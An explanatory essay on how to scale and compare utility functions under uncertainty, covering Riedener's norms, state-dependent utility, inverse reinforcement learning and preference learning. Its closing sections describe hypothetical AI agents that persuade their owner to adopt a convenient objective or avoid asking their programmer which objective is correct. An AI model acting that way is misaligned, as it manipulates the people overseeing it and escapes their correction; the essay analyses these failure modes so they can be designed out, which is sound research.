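- Coherence: prefer credences that support one another.

Suppose someone has always believed that only pleasure has value and now finds evidence that beauty does too. Giving pleasure the same value on both theories is the simplest option. It is also the least radical change, because she adds a value without revising an old one. And if she thinks she missed the value of beauty because she was insensitive to it, that gives her no reason to think she was wrong about pleasure. All three norms support the anchor Tarsney proposed, and none of them requires facts about how valuable pleasure would be if another theory were true.

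The norms can also conflict. Suppose the new theory values only keeping promises, being kind and avoiding wrongs such as lying, and makes a lie a hundred times as bad as failing to do a kindness. Both theories value kindness, so simplicity favours giving it a value of 1 on both. But a lie would then have a value of −100, which implies that she may have been enormously wrong about lying. Conservatism favours a smaller scale, perhaps one on which a kindness has a value of 0.1 and a lie has a value of −10.

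Coherence depends on how she would explain her past mistake. She may think that, if the new theory is true, she failed to see harms as bad because she confused them with mere rule-breaking. In that case the theories should agree about kindness. Or she may think that she idolised kindness because she received so little of it as a child, which suggests that the theories should agree about harm. Riedener doesn't say how to weigh the norms against each other, and accepts that they may need refinement.

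### Is this still subjective?

Riedener's norms can give people who start with different beliefs different scales for the same two theories. He denies that this makes the same comparison true for one person and false for another. On his view, the two people have reason to believe in different versions of the theories. These versions differ only in how much they count under uncertainty, not in absolute strength, which he rejects.

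Riedener also denies that any scale is acceptable. Simplicity and coherence limit a person's scales from the start, and conservatism limits them further as she gathers evidence. The man who thinks he is a superior being can't justify doing as he pleases just by giving some credence to that theory. Unusual starting beliefs still make a difference, but Riedener points out that they do in every standard theory of rational belief. Even philosophers who think evidence strongly constrains our probabilities accept that it doesn't always determine a unique starting point.

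We might also no longer be able to compare what is at stake for two people who disagree. Suppose Albert values only pleasure, while Lydia values pleasure and equality. Riedener suggests taking the point of view of a neutral decision-maker and applying the norms again. The simplest assumption is that Albert and Lydia agree about pleasure and disagree only about equality.

In the example of humans and chickens, the choice of which value to hold fixed depends heavily on a person's past moral beliefs. Someone who has always valued a human life at a million chickens' lives might come to think that the two could be equal. She could suppose that she has either undervalued chickens or overvalued humans by a factor of a million. If most of her moral beliefs concern humans, changing her view of chickens is less radical, so conservatism supports holding the value of humans fixed. If most of them concerned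 chickens, conservatism would support holding the value of chickens fixed instead.

The agent that is unsure about paperclips and staples may have started with both hypotheses. It would then have no earlier beliefs to preserve for the sake of conservatism and no past mistakes to explain for the sake of coherence, which leaves only simplicity as a guide. One rule that seems simple gives a paperclip on one hypothesis the same value as a staple on the other, and our agent then makes six of each. An equally simple rule gives equal values to equal weights of metal. If a paperclip weighs as much as ten staples, a staple is then worth a tenth of a paperclip, and the agent makes ten paperclips. Riedener acknowledges that simplicity may face the same problem as similar principles about probability, whose results depend on how we describe the possibilities.

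## Can choices reveal how much is credence and how much is scale?

An agent's behaviour might settle its scales if nothing else does. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's credence by the bets she would accept. For example, her credence in rain is 0.25 if she is indifferent between getting 25p for certain and getting £1 if it rains. Riedener points out that this definition misrepresents anyone who values each extra pound less than the last. Someone who prefers £1 million for certain to £2 million on a coin toss may still think the coin is fair. Ramsey avoided this problem by working out a person's utilities and credences together from a larger set of choices. If an agent is unsure of its preferences, a similar method might show how much of a hypothesis's influence comes from credence and how much from scale.

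### Betting on a hypothesis

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of the paperclip and staple hypotheses, with a paperclip scale of 1 and a staple scale of 2. We offer it a ticket that yields ten staples if staples are what matters and nothing otherwise. (A reliable referee will announce the truth after the agent has chosen.) The alternative is a lottery with a chance q of yielding ten of whichever object matters. The ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the lottery has

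q × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1.5q.

The agent is indifferent when q is 2/3. De Finetti's method would lead us to conclude that its credence in the staple hypothesis is 2/3, but its credence is 1/2. The two numbers differ because the indifference point depends on how the utility functions are scaled as well as on credence.

Observing more choices wouldn't correct the mistake, because choices depend only on credence times scale. Credence p with utility function u contributes the same to the agent's average as credence p/k with utility function ku.

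Watching the agent learn doesn't separate credence from scale either. If its owner, who is right 80 per cent of the time, says "staples", Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds on the staple hypothesis by four. Our agent's odds, weighted by scale, go from 2:1 to 8:1, and so do those of an agent that started with a credence of 2/3 and equal scales.

To measure the credence, we would need a prize that is worth the same whichever hypothesis is true. For our agent, ten of whichever object matters is worth 1 if paperclips matter and 2 if staples do, so it doesn't qualify, even though the number of objects is the same. We can't tell whether a prize qualifies without already knowing how the scales compare.

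### The husband's bet

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Robert Aumann raised it in a letter to Leonard Savage in January 1971. He described a man whose wife, whom he loves, needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. Aumann argued that the man might well prefer to bet on her survival, because he would hardly enjoy the money if she died.

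Suppose the $100 is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. Betting on her survival has an expected utility of 0.5. A lottery that pays $100 with chance q, however the operation goes, has an expected utility of q × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.625q. He is indifferent between the two when q is 0.8, so he bets as though she had an 80 per cent chance of surviving.

The husband's bets needn't violate any of Savage's axioms. He prefers $100 to nothing whether his wife lives or dies, so learning the result doesn't change how he ranks the prizes. Savage's theorem therefore assigns him a unique probability of 0.8. This probability is unique only because the theorem requires money to have the same utility in both states. Without that requirement, we can fit his bets with any probability strictly between 0 and 1 by adjusting the utilities.

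In his reply, Savage accepted that the difficulty was real, but he wanted to keep the theory by describing outcomes so fully that their value no longer depends on the state. He admitted that this could sound grotesque, since he would have to say that he wouldn't mind being hanged if it did no harm to his health or reputation. The agent with the machine can't use even this approach. A full description of ten staples doesn't settle whether staples matter, and if we add that they do, the outcome can occur only if the staple hypothesis is true.

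Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind (1983) proposed considering both how the husband actually ranks bets and how he would rank them if the states had stated probabilities. Suppose he says that if his wife had a 50 per cent chance of living, he would be indifferent at q = 0.8. Since the two states would be equally likely, the money must be worth four times as much to him if she lives. We can then infer from his actual bets how likely he thinks she is to live.

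### Riedener's hypothetical comparisons

Riedener extends this approach to uncertainty about axiologies, drawing on an earlier paper by Karni and Schmeidler. He uses three kinds of judgement:

- how each hypothesis ranks lotteries over outcomes
- how the agent would rank its prospects if the hypotheses had certain stated probabilities
- how it ranks its prospects given its actual uncertainty.

A prospect in the third group might be "ten staples if staples matter, and five paperclips if paperclips do". It doesn't specify how probable either hypothesis is.

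The three agents below would all bet on the staple hypothesis at q = 2/3, but they give different answers when we ask them to suppose that each hypothesis has probability 0.5.

| Credence in staples | Staple scale | q in the actual bet | q if each hypothesis had probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The last column depends only on the scales. In the bottom row it gives odds of 1:2 on staples, while the actual bet gives 2:1. The agent's credence must account for this fourfold difference, so its odds on the staple hypothesis are 4:1.

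Riedener needs an axiom, Consistency, to link the actual and hypothetical rankings. If the agent actually prefers one of two prospects that differ only in what happens if hypothesis i is true, it must also prefer that one under any stated probabilities that are all positive. The converse must hold too, unless the agent gives hypothesis i no weight. For example, making the staple hypothesis more probable can change how staples weigh against paperclips, but it shouldn't change whether ten staples are better than five if staples matter.

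The theorem also assumes that every ranking satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the hypothetical ranking satisfies the Pareto condition, and that neither the hypotheses nor the actual ranking is indifferent between everything. The hypothetical ranking then determines a utility u(i, x) for each outcome x on each hypothesis i, with one unit and one zero point for all of them. The actual ranking determines values v(i, x), whose zero points can differ between hypotheses. By Consistency,

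v(i, x) = cᵢ · u(i, x) + tᵢ,

where cᵢ is zero for a hypothesis with no weight and positive for the others. Dividing each cᵢ by their total gives numbers that sum to one, and Riedener interprets these as the agent's credences. They are unique.

He applies the method to someone deciding whether to become a vegan. She thinks it would raise animals' welfare by some amount and lower human welfare by 60 per cent of that amount. She is unsure whether animal welfare counts as much as human welfare or half as much. Suppose she says that if the two views were equally probable, a human death on one would count the same as a human death on the other. Human welfare then has the same scale on both. She also says that, given her actual uncertainty, risking two deaths if the equal view is true is as bad as risking one if the half view is true. Her credence in the equal view must therefore be half her credence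 in the other, so the credences are 1/3 and 2/3. Becoming a vegan is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on the equal view and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on the half view, and

1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × (−0.1) = 1/15.

She should become a vegan, although she thinks it more likely than not to be the worse choice.

She would reach the same decision without the hypothetical question. Her answer about the two deaths also fits equal credences, if a human death counts half as much on the equal view. The average value of becoming vegan is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.05, which is still positive. The hypothetical question matters only if we want to know why she gives each view the weight she does.

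### What the hypothetical answers can show

The hypothetical comparisons seem to assume what they are meant to explain, since we can't suppose that an axiology has a probability of 0.5 unless we know what that means. Riedener suggests imagining that God chose the true axiology with a quantum device whose physical chances we know. The probability stated for an axiology is then the chance that the device selected it. This removes the circularity, but the comparisons are still judgements about an imaginary case, so no one can observe what the agent would choose in it.

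Brian Hedden doubts that people have many intuitions about how to rank options when they are unsure what is valuable, while Riedener thinks they have plenty. For example, someone unsure whether equality matters would probably still prefer an equal distribution to a grossly unequal one with slightly more total welfare. But such examples concern people's actual uncertainty, so they constrain only the product of credence and scale. To separate the two, people must also know how they would choose if they thought equality had, say, a 10 per cent chance of mattering.

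The method also assumes that an agent's scales stay the same when it imagines different probabilities. Consistency doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns prospects that differ on only one hypothesis. An agent might treat staples as twice as important in the imaginary case and as equally important in reality. The theorem would still produce a unique set of numbers, but they wouldn't be the agent's credences in any independent sense. Riedener denies that there are hidden credences to discover, and offers the numbers as a precise replacement for a vague everyday idea.

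We could also ask people how confident they are. Riedener replies that a number found by introspection would soon look like a guess, and that people can misjudge their own confidence. The philosopher David Christensen objects to definitions of credence based on preferences alone, because beliefs also affect emotions, health and much else. We might be able to use such effects to measure credence separately from scale. Riedener answers that these signs can conflict, and that someone's considered judgements are a better guide to what she should do than her hormone levels or implicit attitudes.

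In case the split fails, Riedener proposes a theory without credences, which he calls Weighted Value Maximisation. It uses only the agent's actual ranking. If that ranking satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a suitable Pareto condition, each hypothesis has a weighted utility function, and the agent maximises their sum. The theory does not divide the weight into a probability and a value. Fallenstein and Stiennon reach much the same position when they replace credences and representatives with a loudness prior. Riedener would still prefer to have credences, because they connect decisions to evidence. They let us say that someone gives a speciesist view too much weight because her evidence for it is poor, rather than only that her choices seem wrong.

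Vagueness raises the same problem. Suppose an agent has no definite ranking of two options because it accepts any staple loudness between 0.3 and 0.7. It might have equal scales and a credence that is vague across that range, or a credence of 0.5 and a staple scale that is vague between 3/7 and 7/3. Riedener extends his theorem to incomplete rankings by assuming that all the vagueness lies in the values. His axiom requires a single set of stated probabilities under which the hypothetical ranking is identical to the actual one. He admits that this is a very strong assumption and that it almost supplies the credences by itself.

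### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

Instead of asking hypothetical questions, we could look at how an agent plans for its own later choices. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini (2001) studied someone who first chooses a menu and later picks an option from it, once she knows what she wants. If she is unsure now, she may prefer a menu with two options to a menu with either one alone. In their basic model, each set of preferences she might later have has a weight, and the value of a menu is

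Σ p(m) × (the highest u(m, x) among the options x on the menu).

The sum runs over her possible future preferences m. Suppose our traveller books in January and travels in July. In half of all years she wants Cardiff in July, which is then worth 1, and in the other half she wants Bangkok, which is then worth 2. The city she doesn't want is worth 0, and so is Amsterdam. In January, a ticket to Bangkok is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and a flexible ticket to either city is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

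Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini prove that her choices among menus reveal which preferences she thinks she might have. An observer can therefore infer the list of hypotheses that earlier sections assumed. But her choices don't reveal how probable she considers each hypothesis, because p(m) and u(m, x) appear only as a product. She would choose the same menus if she thought she would want Bangkok in two years out of three and assigned utility 1 to either city when she wanted it.

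In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, David Ahn and Todd Sarver (2013) close this gap by also observing what she picks in July. If she flies to Bangkok in half of all years, p is 0.5 for each set of preferences. In January, a ticket to Bangkok is worth as much to her as a 2/3 chance of the flexible ticket and a 1/3 chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok carries twice the weight of Cardiff. Since the probabilities are equal, Bangkok must be worth twice as much to her when she wants it as Cardiff is when she wants Cardiff. Her choices in January and July together determine the probabilities and the relative scales.

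For this to work, adding an option to a menu must be worth something to her in January if and only if she sometimes picks it in July. She can meet this condition and still mispredict the frequencies. Suppose she believes that she will want Bangkok in 80 per cent of years, and it is worth only 0.5 to her when she does. The products are then 0.4 for Bangkok and 0.2 for Cardiff, so she plans as before. If she flies to Bangkok in half of all years, we will conclude that it is worth 2, four times the true value.

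Frequencies are also hard to find when the uncertainty concerns a fixed fact. The traveller's wishes change from year to year, so we can count them. But if either paperclips or staples have mattered all along, the agent finds out which at most once, and we can infer almost nothing from a single result about how confident it was beforehand. Observing many agents with the same evidence wouldn't help if they all discover the same truth, because they would all make the same choice, and the frequency would be 0 or 1 even if every agent had started with a credence of 0.5.

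### Learning what someone else wants

An agent trying to learn another agent's preferences observes choices from the outside. Fallenstein and Stiennon argued that in this case nothing makes the preferences under one hypothesis stronger than those under another. Yet methods that learn preferences from behaviour routinely assign them numbers of a definite size.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, from the behaviour of someone who is pursuing it. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir gave the problem a Bayesian form in 2007. The learner starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on the person's actions. To do this, it needs to know how probable each action is under each reward function. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a in situation s and then acts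 as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. The usual assumption is that her probability of choosing a is proportional to exp(cQ(s, a)), so

P(a | s) = exp(cQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(cQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ she could take. The number c measures how reliably she picks the better action. At c = 0 she chooses at random, and as c grows, she makes fewer mistakes.

With two options, A and B, the probability of choosing A depends only on c times the gap in Q between them. We can therefore recover that product from how often she chooses A:

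c × gap = ln(P(A) / P(B)).

The product is about 1 if she chooses A 73 per cent of the time, and about 2.9 if she chooses it 95 per cent of the time. If we set c to 1, someone who chooses A 95 per cent of the time seems to care almost three times as much as someone who chooses it 73 per cent of the time, but she might just be more careful. No amount of behaviour can separate these two explanations, because multiplying every reward by k multiplies every Q by k, and dividing c by k cancels this exactly.

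How consistently a person chooses gives us some information that ordinary choices between guaranteed outcomes don't. If she chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time and C over D 95 per cent of the time, the utility gap between C and D is about three times the gap between A and B, provided that she is equally careful in both cases. As with choices between lotteries, we learn the ratios of differences within her preferences. To compare the gaps of two people, or of two hypotheses about one person, we have to assume that c is the same for both.

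### How a prior sets the scale

Suppose a person chooses A over B twenty times out of twenty. With c fixed at 1, a larger utility gap between A and B always explains the data better, so there is no best estimate without a prior. If the prior for the gap is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable gap after the twenty choices is about 2.1. If the standard deviation is 10, it is about 5.8. Her preference therefore appears nearly three times as strong under the wider prior, although her choices are the same.

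The shape of the prior also selects a normalisation rule, even before the learner has any data. Suppose that, under the prior, the rewards of the outcomes are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Once we subtract the mean from each list of rewards, the list's length is independent of its direction, so the average length is the same for every preference relation. Averaging over the prior therefore ranks the outcomes as the variance rule does, since that rule gives all these lists equal length. If the rewards are instead independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the difference between the best and worst rewards is independent of where the others lie between them. Every preference relation then has the same average range, so the learner is in effect following the range rule. A programmer who chooses a normal distribution for convenience therefore also chooses the variance rule,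 probably without noticing.

The data then change the scales along with the credences. Suppose we think a person is equally likely to prefer A or B and the gap is equally likely to be 1 or 3. We set c to 1 and see her choose A once.

| She prefers | Gap | Prior | Probability of choosing A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
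| B | 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The odds that she prefers A are now about 5.3 to 1. The average gap is 2.1 if she prefers A but only 1.3 if she prefers B, because her choice would have been very surprising if she strongly preferred B. An agent that acts on the average of the posterior multiplies the odds by the ratio of these gaps, so it gives A 8.7 times the weight of B. It would therefore refuse a trade that loses a seventh of the gap if she prefers A and gains the whole gap if she prefers B, although it would accept this trade if the average gaps were equal.

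The agent should do this if the gaps measure how much she cares. But if they reflect only how carefully she chooses, the agent has counted one observation twice, in its credences and in its scales.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents QVIRL, a method that uses the same exponential rule. Earlier Bayesian methods were slow because they had to work out the best behaviour for many reward functions. QVIRL instead learns a probability distribution over Q-values and calculates the rewards from them in a single step. It can learn from the raw pixels of an Atari game.

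The method's scale comes from the prior over rewards and the constant c, which Bajgar and colleagues call β. In one test they generated 100 small grid worlds with normally distributed rewards and simulated experts whose choices followed the exponential rule with β = 2. They compared QVIRL with a much slower sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. QVIRL's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 89 per cent for the slower method and 52 per cent for an older fast method. The sizes of the rewards had a definite meaning in this test because the simulated experts followed the rule with a known β, which we don't have for a human demonstrator.

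QVIRL's standard policy maximises the average return over the posterior, so it inherits these scales. It scored 71 on a measure where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible behaviour 100, compared with 75 for the slower method. A cautious version instead maximises the average over the worst 10 per cent of cases, and identifying those cases also requires the hypotheses' zero points. Adding a constant to one reward function can move it into or out of the worst 10 per cent. The demonstrations can't reveal such constants because, as Bajgar and colleagues note, adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the probabilities of the demonstrations unchanged.

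### Is the missing unit only a matter of notation?

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why a learner can't identify a reward function. "Experimental" unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under several reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in other environments. A learner can reduce this by watching the person in new environments. Amin and Singh show that if the learner can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another, it needs only a small number of well-chosen environments to recover the reward function as fully as possible.

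"Representational" unidentifiability remains no matter what the learner does. Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every environment with the same states. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant always produces an equivalent function. They regard this freedom as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. To remove it, they rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1, so (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

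That is reasonable when the aim is to identify one agent's reward function. Once the learner knows that function up to a change of units, it can act on it without comparing it with any other. But a learner that has to act earlier may still have several candidates. The choice of units is then harmless only if the candidates already share a common scale, and averaging them in this standard form amounts to using the range rule over states.

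*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) groups the common responses to unidentifiable rewards into three kinds. Some methods pick one reward function by a rule of thumb, such as how clearly it separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. Others add information, such as demonstrations in several environments or direct comparisons between options. More recent work tries to find the whole "feasible set" of reward functions that make the observed behaviour optimal. Keeping the whole set avoids an arbitrary choice until someone has to act on it.

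Lazzati and colleagues relax the idea of a feasible set by measuring how far the expert's behaviour falls short of optimal under each reward function. In their example, an expert always picks a muffin over a cake or a bad soup. A reward function that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1 has a shortfall of 0.01, so it is nearly compatible with her choice. One that gives the muffin and the cake −1 and the soup 1 has a shortfall of 2. They limit rewards to between −1 and 1, but rewards can still be scaled down within those limits. If we multiply the second function by 0.005, it still ranks the soup first, but its shortfall falls to 0.01. A threshold that accepts the first function would therefore also accept this scaled-down version of the second. Lazzati and colleagues mention a multiplicative alternative. A ratio of returns would cancel the unit but depend on the zero point.

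Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, object to the exponential rule itself. Suppose a person is heading for a goal, and we model this as a reward of C for reaching it. If we assume a larger C, the rule implies that she makes fewer mistakes, although neither the task nor the best route has changed. We then have to readjust c, but the model gives us no reference point for this. They also mention a constant reward in every state as a source of the problem, but in their model this adds the same amount to every Q-value and cancels out.

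One proposal is to model choice using the relative advantages of actions instead of their absolute expected returns, so that the model gives the same result for any reward function R and for xR + y, where x is positive. A simple way to do this would be to divide all the Q-values by their overall range before applying the exponential rule. We could then infer only c from a person's consistency, and she would not appear to have stronger preferences merely because she was careful. But her choices would no longer contain any evidence about scale, so a learner averaging over reward functions would have to choose a normalisation rule explicitly. Dividing by the range separately in each situation would also remove the ratios between large and small gaps, making every decision look equally important.

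### Several preferences behind one set of choices

So far the learner has treated each reward function as a separate hypothesis. Many systems instead fit a single utility function to comparisons from many people. Developers of language models, for example, ask people which of two answers is better and apply the exponential rule with two options, known as the Bradley-Terry model. If the people want different things and the data don't record who made which comparison, the system combines their preferences without anyone deciding how.

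Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the combination is. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. If the system sees every pair of options equally often, its learned utility function ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

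The reason is fairly simple. Let p(a, b) be the proportion of comparisons in which people choose a over b, and let û be the learned utility function. When the system has fitted the data as well as it can, the predicted and actual wins of every option match:

Σ P̂(a beats b) = Σ p(a, b),

where both sums run over all options b, and P̂ is the probability that the model predicts from û(a) − û(b). Each term on the left rises with û(a). An option with a higher learned utility must therefore have more wins in total, so the two rankings agree.

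Suppose 55 per cent of people want paperclips, 45 per cent want staples, and everyone always chooses the option with more of what they want. The options are ten paperclips, ten staples, and six of each. Ten paperclips wins 55 per cent of its comparisons, six of each wins 50 per cent, and ten staples wins 45 per cent, so the learned function ranks ten paperclips first. Averaging people's utility functions, each scaled from 0 to 1, would instead rank six of each first with 0.6, ahead of ten paperclips with 0.55 and ten staples with 0.45.

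The Borda count needs no scales because it uses only the results of comparisons, but its ranking depends on which options people compare. Suppose we add nine staples and eight staples to the list. Nobody prefers either of these to ten staples, and the people who want paperclips are indifferent between all three, so they choose at random. Ten staples now beats each new option in 72.5 per cent of comparisons, which raises its overall score to 59 per cent. Ten paperclips stays at 55 per cent. The learned function now ranks ten staples first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

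If people make mistakes, larger gaps in utility lead to more consistent choices, but this effect is limited because nobody can choose an option more than 100 per cent of the time. Under the exponential rule with c = 1, raising the gap from 1 to 3 increases the probability of the better choice from 73 to 95 per cent, while raising it from 3 to 300 adds less than 5 points. The Borda count would agree with the average utility if the probability of choosing an option rose linearly with the gap, but under the exponential rule it doesn't.

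Siththaranjan et al. propose learning a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. A developer can take a wide spread as a sign that hidden context may be affecting the comparisons. But the developer still has to decide how to combine the different preferences, and the sizes of the learned utilities depend on how consistently people choose.

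## How do the scales affect an agent that can learn its own objective?

If an agent learns for certain that staples are what matters, the scales stop affecting its choices, because every utility function for the one remaining hypothesis ranks its options the same way. Until then, the scales help determine how much the agent will give up to learn its objective and how much evidence it needs before it changes what it does.

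### When the agent can never find out

In *Moral Uncertainty*, an entry on the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and others imagine an agent whose objective depends on a quantum coin. Someone flipped the coin inside a sealed box and then destroyed it. The agent should maximise U₁ if the coin landed heads and U₂ if it landed tails, but it thinks it can never learn which. It will therefore behave as though it were certain that its utility function is 0.5U₁ + 0.5U₂.

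Suppose heads means that paperclips matter and tails means that staples do. With the 0-to-1 functions, each extra item of either kind adds 0.05 to the average, so the agent acts as if it were sure that a paperclip and a staple are worth the same. If we double the staple function, it acts as if it were sure that a staple is worth two paperclips. It will always behave like an agent that has this exchange rate, so choosing the scales amounts to choosing its preferences.

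The Arbital entry also describes an agent that values cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at €10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a reason to study history. If both possibilities are equally likely and a cake costs €9, buying without checking who shot whom gains nothing on average. Checking first gains €1 half the time, so it is worth up to 50 cents.

The euro provides a common scale in this example. Suppose we double every utility, including that of money, in the worlds where Oswald was the killer. The agent's preferences within those worlds stay the same, but it will no longer buy a cake for €8.80 without checking, because the possible loss of 80 cents now counts double.

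A society that maximises a weighted sum of its citizens' utilities is in a similar position. Fallenstein and Stiennon point out that no evidence could show which citizen is right. The society therefore has no reason to give up paperclips or staples to find out which object "really" matters, so its weights stay fixed.

### What the agent would give up to know

Our agent's machine can make ten paperclips, ten staples or six of each. Suppose the agent can first ask a reliable referee which object matters, and then make nine of that object instead of ten. On the 0-to-1 functions, asking scores 0.9 under either hypothesis, so its score doesn't depend on the staple loudness L. Ten paperclips score 1 − L, ten staples score L, and six of each score 0.6. Asking is therefore best when L is between 0.1 and 0.9.

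At equal credences, asking therefore remains best until one function's scale is more than nine times the other's. Without the referee, making six of each was best only if neither scale was more than one and a half times the other, so being able to ask makes the agent's behaviour much less sensitive to the scales. But if the staple function's scale is more than nine times the other's, the agent makes ten staples without asking, although it thinks there is a 50% chance that staples are worthless.

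The most the agent would give up to learn the truth is the difference between 1 and the score of its best option without asking. With a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis and a paperclip scale of 1, this gives:

| Staple scale | Staple loudness | Best choice without asking | Most it would give up to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Six of each | 4 items |
| 2 | 0.67 | Ten staples | 3.3 items |
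| 4 | 0.8 | Ten staples | 2 items |
| 9 | 0.9 | Ten staples | 1 item |
| 99 | 0.99 | Ten staples | 0.1 items |

(Giving up 0.1 items means accepting a 10 per cent chance of losing one.)

If there is no penalty for asking, the agent asks regardless of the scales, provided that it gives both hypotheses some weight. A designer who isn't confident in her chosen scales can therefore limit the harm from a poor choice by keeping the penalty for asking small.

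### How evidence changes loudness

Evidence multiplies the odds between the loudnesses by the same factor as the odds between the credences, because the scales don't change. For an answer e,

L(staples | e) / L(paperclips | e) = [P(e | staples) / P(e | paperclips)] × [L(staples) / L(paperclips)].

Suppose the credences are equal and the staple function has nine times the scale, so the loudness odds on staples are 9 to 1. The agent can't consult the referee, but it can question people who are each independently right 80 per cent of the time. If one person says "paperclips", the odds fall to 9 to 4, the staple loudness falls to 0.69, and the agent still makes ten staples. If a second person agrees, the odds become 9 to 16, the loudness falls to 0.36, and the agent makes ten paperclips. Ten answers of "paperclips" would outweigh a millionfold difference in scale, because 4¹⁰ is slightly more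 than a million.

Evidence can correct a badly chosen scale fairly quickly, but the same scale can stop the agent from gathering that evidence. At odds of 9 to 1, a single answer never changes what the agent makes, so the agent wouldn't give up anything to hear one. Hearing two answers raises its score from 0.9 to 0.928 if it plans to make paperclips when both people say "paperclips" and staples otherwise. An agent that judged each question separately would never start asking, but Fallenstein and Stiennon's agent avoids this mistake because it compares whole strategies.

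The loudnesses still don't predict what the agent will hear. If they were credences, they would imply a 74 per cent chance that the first person says "staples", but the actual chance is 50 per cent.

Loudness can also change in a predictable direction. An agent that updates by Bayes' theorem can't expect its credence to rise on average, because that would be a reason to raise it now. But if our agent could consult the referee after all, its staple loudness would go from 0.9 to either 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it should expect an average of 0.5. This fall is harmless because it comes only from dividing the loudnesses by their total after each observation. Anyone checking whether an agent is steering its own learning should therefore look for predictable changes in its credences, not its loudnesses.

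### When actions can change the objective

Asking the referee reveals which hypothesis is true without making it true. If the agent could also change which hypothesis is true, the zero points of its utility functions would no longer cancel. Adding a constant b to the function for hypothesis m would add

b × P(m | s)

to the expected utility of strategy s, and this amount would differ between strategies.

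Suppose again that the staple function runs from 100 to 101 and the paperclip function from 0 to 1. If the agent consults the referee and makes nine of the right object, its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 100.9 = 50.9. If it uses all its material to persuade its owner to care only about staples, it makes nothing but gets a utility of 100. The agent therefore chooses persuasion, even though making nothing is the worst outcome under both hypotheses.

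Setting both minimum values to 0 removes the reason for this choice, but a difference in scale can lead the agent to make a similar one. If the staple function runs from 0 to 2 and persuasion takes no resources, the agent will persuade its owner to want staples, because ten staples are worth 2 and ten paperclips only 1.

### Cake or death

Stuart Armstrong explored this kind of problem in a forum post, *Cake, or death!* An agent gives equal credence to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which function is correct without losing any utility. If it asks, it will either bake a cake worth 1 or cause three deaths worth 3, for an expected utility of 2. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, with an expected utility of 1.5, so it should ask.

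Armstrong describes two mistakes that would stop the agent from asking. In the "naive" version, the agent uses its present credences to judge what it will do after hearing the answer. A cake counts for 0.5 and three deaths for 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 from causing three deaths without asking. In the "sophisticated" version, the agent judges each outcome by the objective it will have by then, but its credences change only when it hears an answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake a cake worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences stay equal, and it can cause three deaths for an expected utility of 1.5.

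We can see how far these mistakes depend on the scales by letting three deaths have a value of d instead of 3.

| Version | Value of asking | Value of not asking | When the agent refuses to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1 + d)/2 | The larger of 1/2 and d/2 | Never |
| Naive | (1 + d)/4 | The larger of 1/2 and d/2 | Whenever d is not 1 |
| Sophisticated | 1 | The larger of 1/2 and d/2 | When d is more than 2 |

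No choice of scale makes the naive agent prefer to ask, although it is indifferent at d = 1. The sophisticated agent asks if we give both functions a range of 1, but this only hides the fault, because the agent would give up as much as half the value of a cake to hear the programmer say "cake" even though it already knows that will be the answer.

Armstrong fixes this by requiring that no action can change the agent's expected credence in any utility function. An agent that knows its programmer would say "cake" must then already value only cake, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

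*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) showed that this was not enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to make. It will find out before acting, so it expects a utility of 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the correct objective is the harder one, it will make only one item, for a utility of 1. It would therefore rather not be told, even though being told leaves its credence in each objective at 0.5. Armstrong concludes that the requirement must also hold for credences conditional on any fact, such as cakes being easy to make.

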